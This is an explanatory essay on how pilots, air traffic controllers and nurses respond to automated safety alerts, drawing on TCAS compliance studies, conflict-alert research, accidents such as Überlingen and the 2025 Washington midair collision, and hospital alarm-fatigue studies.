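Most of the pilots who went the wrong way according to Method A did not according to Method B, but compliance with climb and descend orders was still poor. Pilots made no detectable response, or the wrong one, to 72 of the 270 climb and descend orders (27%), compared with 32 of the 759 level-off orders (4%). Compliance was worst among aircraft in level flight, where 24 of the 38 told to climb or descend stayed level. Pilots told to level off were often about to do so anyway, while those told to climb or descend had to leave an altitude that a controller had assigned.

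### What the pilots say

EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots about the five years to 2017, and 3,800 from 90 countries replied. Earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow orders had ranged from 1% to 35%. *TCAS RA Survey* puts the figure at around 11%, based on the replies. In 45% of those cases the pilots said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye, which EUROCONTROL does not accept as a valid reason. In another 15% they said the order had ended before they could respond, and in 11% that they were too close to the ground. Perhaps 38% of the refusals were legitimate.

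The survey is compatible with the radar study if pilots count only clear failures as not following an order. A pilot who levelled off a few seconds late would probably say they had followed it. If only no response and an opposite response count as failures, Method B gives 10%, close to the survey's 11%. The match may be partly luck, since the survey was voluntary and included orders too short for the radar study. Memory is also weak evidence here, as shown by the pilots who recalled nonexistent signs of an engine fire.

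### Did the refusals make flying less safe?

In a EUROCONTROL study, Michalski and Drozdowski could not show that crews who followed collision-avoidance orders were safer than crews who did not. They looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. Judged by Method B, the seven crews who followed a climb or descend order passed an average of about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 who did not respond. Michalski and Drozdowski write in their summary that this confirms the safety benefits of compliance, but in their conclusions they write that the study is "not well placed" to determine whether safety suffers. Seven cases are very few, and nobody knows how far apart those aircraft would have passed without the order.

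The results for level-off orders show why little can be concluded from such averages. Among climbing aircraft told to level off, those that Method A classed as flying the wrong way passed farther from the other aircraft (872 feet) than those that followed the order (615 feet). Defying TCAS did not make them safer, as many were just late in levelling off at an altitude that was safe all along.

Londner and Moss had far more data, with 80,955 US encounters in which the first order was to climb or descend. They used an easier test, a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and pilots passed it 56% of the time. Those who responded tended to finish with more vertical separation. But among those who did not, separations clustered at 500 and 1,000 feet, the distances that normal procedures prescribe, so many of the ignored orders were evidently needless.

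### The pilot's eyes and the other crew

Refusing a false alert spares the passengers an unnecessary manoeuvre and the controller some trouble, but refusing a correct one may kill everyone on two aircraft. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, then under the cost rule from the first section a pilot should obey whenever the chance of preventing a collision exceeds about 1 in 100,000. A pilot who refuses because the other aircraft is in plain sight therefore needs a nearly equally small chance of being wrong about which aircraft it is or about being able to keep clear of it. IFATCA tells pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display.

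The case for letting pilots use discretion is strongest on approaches to parallel runways. Two aircraft descend side by side, the pilots can often see each other, and TCAS is prone to needless alerts. Obeying an order to climb means abandoning the landing. In Londner and Moss's data, pilots obeyed 7% of the orders that would have reversed their direction on such approaches, compared with 47% elsewhere. We would expect this difference if pilots were using what they know about the situation.

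Pilots' discretion looks worse away from parallel runways. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters of a dangerous kind, excluding parallel approaches. In one version, every pilot had the same 66% chance of responding to a climb or descend order. In another, the chance varied with the circumstances as it did in the radar data, around the same average. The second version produced more near-collisions because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. So the orders that pilots overrode were not reliably the needless ones. However, the response rates came mostly from encounters that were never dangerous, and pilots might behave differently when a collision is close.

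A refusal also affects the people in the other aircraft, who had no say in it. In November 2011, a controller who had trouble reading the altitude labels on his display cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards another 757, flown by Thomas Cook. TCAS ordered the Finnair crew to climb and the Thomas Cook crew to descend. The Finnair crew kept descending and later reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew, who had obeyed, then received a second order to climb instead. The Finnair pilots may have judged the aircraft's relative positions correctly, but the Thomas Cook crew could not know that.

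### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The worst case of this kind happened at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

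The Boeing's crew obeyed their TCAS order to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already started descending on the controller's instruction, and they kept descending although they noticed that their TCAS order contradicted him. The controller, who did not know about either TCAS order, repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The aircraft collided a little over half a minute after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

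Germany's air accident investigators named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's continued descent against the TCAS order. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply break a clear rule. The descent was a harmful override, but it came from trusting the controller, whose information was poorer than that of TCAS. The pilots had no evidence of their own that the TCAS order was wrong.

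A reversal might still have prevented the collision. If TCAS had told the Boeing's crew, who were following its orders, to climb, the two aircraft would have separated, as the two 757s did in 2011. Instead it told the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in the reversal logic among the reasons for replacing the previous version. Another reason was the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had not decided to refuse but mistakenly responded to in the opposite direction.

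Such cases continued after the rules were made clearer. In June 2011, over Switzerland, a controller's error put a German Wings Airbus and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting tracks. TCAS ordered the Hahn Air crew to climb, but they followed a controller's clearance to descend, against their company's procedures. The two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally, and neither crew saw the other. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers, and the investigators could not explain their actions.

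### When the aircraft flies the manoeuvre

On most aircraft the pilot has to fly the TCAS order by hand, so a pilot who freezes or hesitates has in effect refused it. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot, which then flies the order unless the pilots disconnect it. The pilots still have the final decision, but doing nothing now means complying. IFATCA advises crews who have this function to leave the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre closely. A companion function is meant to prevent needless orders by slowing the aircraft as it nears its assigned altitude. This could improve compliance as much as any pressure on pilots, since pilots who receive needless orders may learn to ignore later ones.

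The case for the linked autopilot rests more on reasoning than on results. The radar study grouped aircraft by type, not by whether the autopilot could fly the order, and found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing. The experimental evidence is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of simulator runs but were in compliance for an average of 96.6% of the time that an order lasted, so the compliance rate again depends heavily on the definition. An automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance. However, for orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance. Pilots may have been tempted to take over because such an order looks wrong from the cockpit, but that is a guess.

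The F-16 fighter has an automatic system to prevent a different kind of collision, flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, by which time an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up. If the pilot has not, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. The pilot can override it throughout. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving at least ten pilots since it entered service in 2014. One was a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning. This count excludes unwanted pull-ups, so it does not by itself show the system's false-alarm rate.

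This arrangement would be hard to use in TCAS. The F-16's system avoids terrain, which does not move, so it can leave the pilot nearly all the available time before it acts. Two airliners need most of that time to get safely apart, and each crew's escape maneuver depends on what the other crew has already begun to do.

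## Conflict alerts in air traffic control

TCAS gives pilots an order to follow, but the automated warnings that controllers on the ground receive contain no instructions. A *conflict alert* means that two aircraft are on course to come closer together than the rules allow. A *minimum safe altitude warning* means that an aircraft is on course to fly too low over terrain, buildings or masts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, requires controllers to find out at once why a conflict alert has appeared and then do whatever is appropriate. A controller who looks, judges the situation safe and stays silent has therefore followed the rule.

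### Why the alerts come early

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes how both alerts are calculated. The computer projects each aircraft's path over a set period, the *look-ahead time*. The alert comes on if any projected position is too close to another aircraft, or to the ground or an obstacle.

The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide what to do and speak to the pilot, for the pilot to acknowledge and act, and for the aircraft to respond. The radio exchange alone takes about 11 seconds on average. Suppose two aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart and are approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. With a look-ahead time of 75 seconds, the alert comes on when they are almost 24 nautical miles apart.

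Aircraft may change course before a predicted conflict occurs. In one of Allendoerfer and colleagues' examples, two aircraft are flying towards the same point from opposite directions, and one is due to turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The computer's projection leaves out the planned turn, so it raises an alert for a conflict that the turn will prevent. A shorter look-ahead time would prevent this false alarm, but it would also make some true alerts come too late. Designers choose to warn early because a missed conflict can end in a collision.

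Altitude warnings have the same weakness. On some approaches, pilots have no signal marking a steady glide path and may descend steeply to a published altitude before levelling off. *Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms* explains that this descent can set off a warning even though the pilot intends to level off. The safe altitudes come from a grid laid over the map, and facilities don't always set it well. In one recording that Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed, a pilot asks why flying an approach exactly as published produces low-altitude alerts. The controller replies that the grid has the wrong altitudes, that he has to pass the warnings on anyway, and that he doesn't know whether anyone will ever fix it.

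### Most alerts got no reply

Allendoerfer and colleagues collected alert records from 22 American facilities, mostly covering a week. Five were en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 were terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. The centres averaged 220 conflict alerts an hour each during their busiest hours. The researchers then listened to radio and telephone recordings from the sectors and hours with the most alerts. They counted a response if the controller had acted on the problem, such as by telling a pilot about nearby traffic or ordering a turn.

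| Alert | Facilities | Alerts examined | No recorded response | No response, or controller acted before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | En-route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alert | Terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warning | En-route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude warning | Terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

The researchers classed every unanswered alert as a nuisance because none led to an operational error, the FAA's term for allowing aircraft to get too close to each other or to an obstacle. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave the same four percentages as estimates of how many alerts were unnecessary, although they are non-response rates. The last column adds the alerts that came on after the controller had already acted, about two-thirds of those that got a response. For conflict alerts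 in the centres, 62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38% comes to about 87%.

Many of the unanswered alerts needed no answer. About half the aircraft involved in the centres' conflict alerts, and 85% of those in their altitude warnings, were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements. Nearly a third of the centres' conflict alerts disappeared within 12 seconds, before a reply could have had any effect. When an alert came before any response, controllers typically took 78 seconds to issue a traffic advisory. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that they were waiting to see how the situation developed. That is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from a recording whether a silent controller was watching the situation or had not noticed it.

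Allendoerfer and colleagues also cite experiments in which people did better without an automated aid once its reliability fell below 70%. They argue that, with more than 80% of its alerts unnecessary, the conflict alert system would have to improve dramatically before anyone could conclude that it helps much. This argument confuses reliability with the share of alerts that are necessary. In experiments of this kind, such as Wickens and Colcombe's, reliability is the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert. A conflict alert system correctly gives no alert for a great many pairs of aircraft, so it can be highly reliable even if most of its alerts are unnecessary. The imaginary alert in the first section, for example, was right in 95% of cases, yet about five in six of its alerts were false.

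### Did controllers ignore true alerts?

To tell whether controllers neglect true alerts, researchers have to separate them from false ones and check how controllers responded. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) did this in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, using radar tracks from around 495 conflict alerts in en-route control. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, with rates from 28% to 58%. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of them false.

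Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that facilities with more false alarms had more true alerts that went unanswered or got a late response, as would be expected if false alarms had taught controllers to ignore alerts. The centres with more false alerts did have more non-responses overall, but this could happen even if controllers ignored only false alerts. If controllers at two centres answered every true alert and no false ones, a centre where 58% of alerts were false would have about twice the non-response rate of one where 28% were false.

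Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came on, which agrees with the FAA recordings. They concluded that the alert calculations needed no substantial change. Allendoerfer and colleagues had urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because they expected the large number of nuisance alerts to dull controllers' responses to real alerts.

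That expectation came largely from research outside air traffic control, including laboratory studies of the "cry wolf" effect. The effect is not always large. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots, false alarms reduced compliance only by delaying responses about a second in some conditions, and they did not significantly slow responses overall. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that the delay may partly explain why pilots judged conflicts more accurately when false alarms were more common, because the situation had time to become clearer. But most of the alerts in their experiments were true, and they warn that the effect could be larger where most are false.

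A likely reason for the difference is that controllers have their own information and are already working to keep aircraft apart, which is their main job. The student pilots also had a joystick task, and the alert signaled when to look at the traffic. Controllers watch the same aircraft that the computer tracks and often know about turns and level-offs that its projection omits. They can therefore dismiss many alerts for good reason, and they lose less by distrusting the system than someone who depends on it to know when to look.

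One result from Wickens and colleagues limits this reassurance. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were more inclined to leave detection to the system (reliance) but less inclined to act when it alerted them (compliance). A controller's own judgement is probably weakest in these conflicts. Wickens and colleagues suggested that designers might modify the system to help with them.

### A centre where almost every alert was false

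Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a West African centre whose system raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 were false. In 229 cases the system had treated a single aircraft as two, because its radar position and the position it broadcast did not match. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. The other 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were safely apart, and Diack and colleagues attribute these to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace.

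Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they examined such alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they simply inhibited them. No incident occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues think this may be partly because the controllers had other, more accurate tools for predicting conflicts. But two true alerts are far too few to show whether the seven would miss a real conflict. Checking every alert is worthwhile when nothing else would reveal the conflict, as long as missing a real conflict is more than about 157 times as bad as an unnecessary check, which it almost certainly is. The seven controllers' habit is therefore defensible only if they can count on finding real conflicts some other way.

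### Rare failures and small samples

About 270 of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues examined were true, an average of about 54 at each of the five facilities. Even if controllers at one facility answered all 54, they could still be ignoring more than 5% of true alerts in the long run. When no failures have occurred, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of cases, which here is about 5.6%.

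The FAA sample has the same limitation. It contained 311 unanswered conflict alerts and no operational errors, so errors could still follow up to about 1% of unanswered alerts. At the busiest times, a 1% rate would mean more than one error an hour at each centre. The real rate is presumably far lower, so a sample of this size had little chance of including even one error.

The comparison between facilities could also miss an effect common to all five. Even the lowest false-alert rate was 28%, and if that is enough to make controllers less attentive, their attention may have fallen equally at every facility.

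The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, cited 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. These cases can't establish a failure rate, because investigators study flights on which something went wrong. But the 22 facilities in the FAA study recorded more than 48,000 alerts in about a week, even though the centres supplied only two hours of data a day. With that many alerts, a failure rate far too low to show up in a sample of 495 could easily produce 11 accidents in a few years.

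False alarms can also lead people to silence the equipment. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation, reported by the NTSB in 2000, which found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the altitude-warning speaker with paper and masking tape. The FAA then ordered managers to inspect their speakers. According to IFATCA (2025), nuisance alerts have led some air traffic providers to switch off safety systems completely. Studies of how controllers respond to alerts miss this harm because a switched-off system produces no alerts.

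### Washington, 29 January 2025

An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at night near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that one controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, 12 aircraft in all by the last 90 seconds. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually, and he agreed.

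In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) reports that the conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch just then, blocking the words "pass behind that". The crew again said they had the jet in sight, but investigators believe they may have been looking at another aircraft, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

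The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. The alert is audible on the recording less than two seconds before his question, so it may have prompted him without his remembering it. He did not ignore the danger in either case, but in Soper's account he failed to issue the formal safety alert that the situation required, with the jet's updated position and, if feasible, another course to fly. That might have given the crews a chance to avoid the collision, although there was little time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert.

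The FAA study's method would count this alert as answered. It would even class the alert as redundant, because the controller had told the crew about the jet before the alert came on. A recorded response is therefore no better a guide to safety than a missing one. The controller knew about both aircraft but wrongly believed that the helicopter crew were avoiding the right jet, and an alert can be most useful when a controller thinks a problem is already solved.

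Wilson (2026), in a companion presentation to Soper's, described conflict alerts as common at this tower and raised the concern that controllers had become desensitised to them. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Wilson argued that clearer signs of severity would speed up responses, and Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts in 2007. The experimental support for graded alerts is weak. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle alert level for borderline cases, and in some conditions the pilots responded more slowly or did worse at the joystick task. However, that middle level indicated uncertainty about the conflict rather than how little time remained, which is what a controller with 26 seconds left needs to know.

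## Bedside monitor alarms in hospitals

Nurses are often in another room when a patient's monitor sounds, unlike air traffic controllers, who can see the aircraft that an alert is about. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia where most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go to the room to find out whether the alarm mattered.

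### From heartbeat to alarm

Electrodes on the patient's skin pick up the heart's electrical activity. Each beat produces a sharp spike, the *QRS complex*, and the monitor counts the spikes to get the heart rate. Other sensors measure blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. If a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) studied intensive care units in San Francisco where the usual limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute for heart rate and 90% for oxygen.

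The monitor also checks for dangerous rhythms. It reports *asystole*, a stopped heart, when it detects no spike for five or six seconds. It reports *ventricular tachycardia*, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, when it counts at least six such beats in a row at 100 a minute or more.

A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia. In one of Drew and colleagues' examples, six of the seven available views of the heart showed what looked like an emergency, while the seventh showed a normal rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two views, neither of them the normal one, so anyone reading it would have had to look at the patient to tell whether the emergency was real.

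Some patients set off false alarms without moving. If the heartbeat spikes on their ECG are weak, the monitor misses some beats and reports a pause or a stopped heart. Pacemakers and certain conduction faults widen the spikes, so normal beats look as if they came from the lower chambers. The monitors had a special mode for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. A noisy electrode can also cause the monitor to miss dangerous rhythms, because it stops checking for them if the noise continues. The monitor sounds a technical warning when this happens, but a nurse who has learned to ignore such warnings may leave the patient unprotected.

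### One month in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for the 461 patients treated in five units during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms, using all seven views and any pressure or oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% were false.

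| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 107 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 260 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 502 | 87% |
| Pause of 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 224 | 95% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 1,405 | 89% |

One patient with weak spikes produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The researchers judged only alarms, so they didn't measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

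Many true alarms also required no treatment. One patient had an implanted device that stopped 334 episodes of ventricular tachycardia. Of the other 168 true alarms for that rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders. Roughly one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, signalled such an emergency.

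### True alarms that need no action

Bonafide and colleagues called an alarm *valid* if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and *actionable* if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In paediatric intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. The team favoured patients with many alarms when choosing whom to study, so the percentages may differ for a typical child.

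In intensive care, most alarms were valid but needed no action. Heart-rate alarms were the extreme case, with 95% valid and 1% actionable. Their limits were too narrow for the children being monitored, a problem that better electrodes could not have fixed. On the ward, where most alarms were invalid, movement and poor contact mattered more. An alarm's positive predictive value depends on whether it is calculated from valid alarms or actionable ones. For a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient, the relevant figure is the share of alarms that need action.

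### How long nurses take to come

Bonafide and colleagues used up to six cameras in each room to measure the time from an alarm until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. They included only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They then compared response times by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

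| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care: 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care: 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward: 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward: 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward: 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

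In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more useless alarms than after fewer than 30. The pattern was less clear on the wards, where the median response time was slightly shorter in the group with the most useless alarms, but the slowest quarter of responses in that group took nearly an hour or longer. The groups with the most alarms are small, and their data probably come from a handful of children.

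Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the results in the table, but with 36 nurses and 40 patients, they could not adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse who has spent an hour at another bedside will be slow to answer, and alarms pile up in the meantime. The researchers also counted alarms from the same patient, so a nurse may have learned that this child's oxygen sensor keeps slipping. That nurse would have a good reason to be slow, and could still answer another child's alarm quickly.

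Their next study was large enough to take several influences into account at once. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference. Other things did:

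| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other children |
| Earlier alarm that had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min without one |
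| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family there |

Most of these differences make sense if nurses are estimating how likely the child is to be in danger, which is how Bonafide and colleagues interpret them. Parents can call for help, and a child who has needed rescuing once may need it again. Experienced nurses' slower responses are harder to interpret. These nurses may be better at judging which alarms can wait, or they may have become too quick to assume that an alarm can wait. The study covered only a medical unit, so it does not rule out the steeper pattern in intensive care.

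More frequent alarms had at most a weak effect on how quickly staff responded in Swedish emergency departments. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. They took a median of 132 seconds to confirm low-severity alarms, and about 5 extra alarms an hour added one second. But confirming an alarm may only involve pressing a button, so it is a much weaker test of response than going to the bedside.

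These response times don't show whether nurses' decisions are better than relying on the alarm alone, because a nurse who doesn't go to the bedside may be overriding the alarm, postponing a visit or unaware of the alarm. By contrast, a doctor who dismisses a prescribing alert leaves a record of an override. Since 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, going to every alarm is worthwhile if missing an actionable one is at least 234 times as bad as a wasted trip, as it surely is when a child has stopped breathing. But nurses don't have time to go to every alarm. At the rate Drew and colleagues recorded, a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and spending two minutes at the bedside for each would take more than six hours.

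### Answering a share of the alarms

Laboratory experiments isolate the "cry wolf" effect better than hospital recordings can, because the experimenter decides how many alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

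Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a student answers 25 at random, on average about 6 of those answered will be true and 19 false, which leaves 19 true alarms unanswered.

| Strategy | False alarms answered | True alarms ignored | Total cost if both errors count 1 | Total cost if ignoring a true alarm counts 10 |
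|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Answer none | 0 | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Answer 25 at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 206 |

If both errors are equally bad, the student should answer none of the alarms. If ignoring a true alarm is ten times as bad, the student should answer all of them. Matching is never the best choice, because the student is in effect following the first strategy a quarter of the time and the second for the rest. The cost always falls between the two. (If ignoring a true alarm is exactly three times as bad, all three strategies cost the same.)

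This argument fails when people have some way to tell which alarms are true. A nurse who answers a quarter of the alarms promptly might be choosing the right quarter. The gap between response times of 1.2 minutes for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes for all other alarms shows that nurses do not choose at random. So a low response rate in a hospital is not by itself evidence of probability matching, even though it looks similar to the students' behaviour.

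### Reducing the number of alarms

Removing useless alarms should help nurses respond faster if those alarms are what slows them down. The simplest of several ways to do this is to widen the alarm limits. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rate by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. However, so few alarms signal emergencies that a small study could easily miss an increase in harm.

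Adjusting alarm limits for each patient can help even more. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Over six days, the patient set off more than 30,000 alarms for these two conditions, which the staff already knew about. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have prevented most of them.

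A short delay before the alarm sounds keeps brief disturbances from setting it off. In the cardiac unit, 91% of the 6,196 alarms for a change in the *ST segment*, a part of the heart trace that can reveal a poor blood supply, ended within a minute. Doctors count such a change as a sign of poor blood supply only if it lasts at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have done very little harm. Delay is dangerous for ventricular tachycardia, however. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms, but it would also have delayed the 12 life-threatening ones by half a minute.

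Changing the electrodes every day improves the signal. It is part of the CEASE bundle, which also covers communication, whether a patient needs monitoring, individual alarm limits and staff education. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 31% fall in alarms after one hospital team introduced the bundle. It is unclear how much of the fall came from changing the electrodes, because the team introduced all the measures together.

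In a project reported by Medical Xpress (2017), staff cut alarms from heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators by more than 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but four months later they were answering alarms no faster. This is evidence against a simple link between the number of alarms and response time, although observers watched for only 20 minutes at a time. One possible reason is that nurses did not notice that a larger share of alarms now needed action. If 1% of the original alarms needed action and staff removed only useless ones, that share would rise to about 3.5%, and nurses would still find nothing to do after 96 or 97 of every 100 alarms.

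In 2024, Topçu and colleagues tried to change nurses' habits by placing a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul. They compared its 62 nurses with 53 in three other units. After 15 days, average response times in the checklist unit had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Response times in the other units hardly changed, but those units had no critical alarms to compare. This is weak evidence, since the nurses in a single unit may have improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist. In the other units, the average response time for medium-priority alarms and its spread were also identical to the decimal before and after, which would hardly ever happen on two separate days of observation.

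In another study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, training nurses with a written manual modestly raised the share of effective responses, from 39% to 47%. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. In the other cases, nurses silenced or disabled the alarm without finding the cause, ignored it, or came late.

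Whether patients fare better matters more, but there is little evidence on it. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that benefits varied and that bundles of measures had not been shown to work better than single measures. It found little direct evidence on how well staff watched over patients or whether improvements lasted. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers trying to reduce alarm fatigue have no common definition of it. Topçu and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire, while Bonafide and colleagues inferred it from delays in responding to alarms.

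### Deaths attributed to alarm fatigue

The best-known American case became public in 2010. A patient at a prestigious hospital went into cardiac arrest after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues report that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The agency took the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of fatigue. This is reasonable to suspect, but people may also fail to recall an alarm because they were out of earshot, were busy with an emergency, or heard it and later forgot.

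Official bodies have drawn the same conclusion from larger collections of cases. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, identified alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related incidents it examined. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has also linked deaths to alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues write that the agency and a professional association warned of deaths that occurred after staff silenced alarms.

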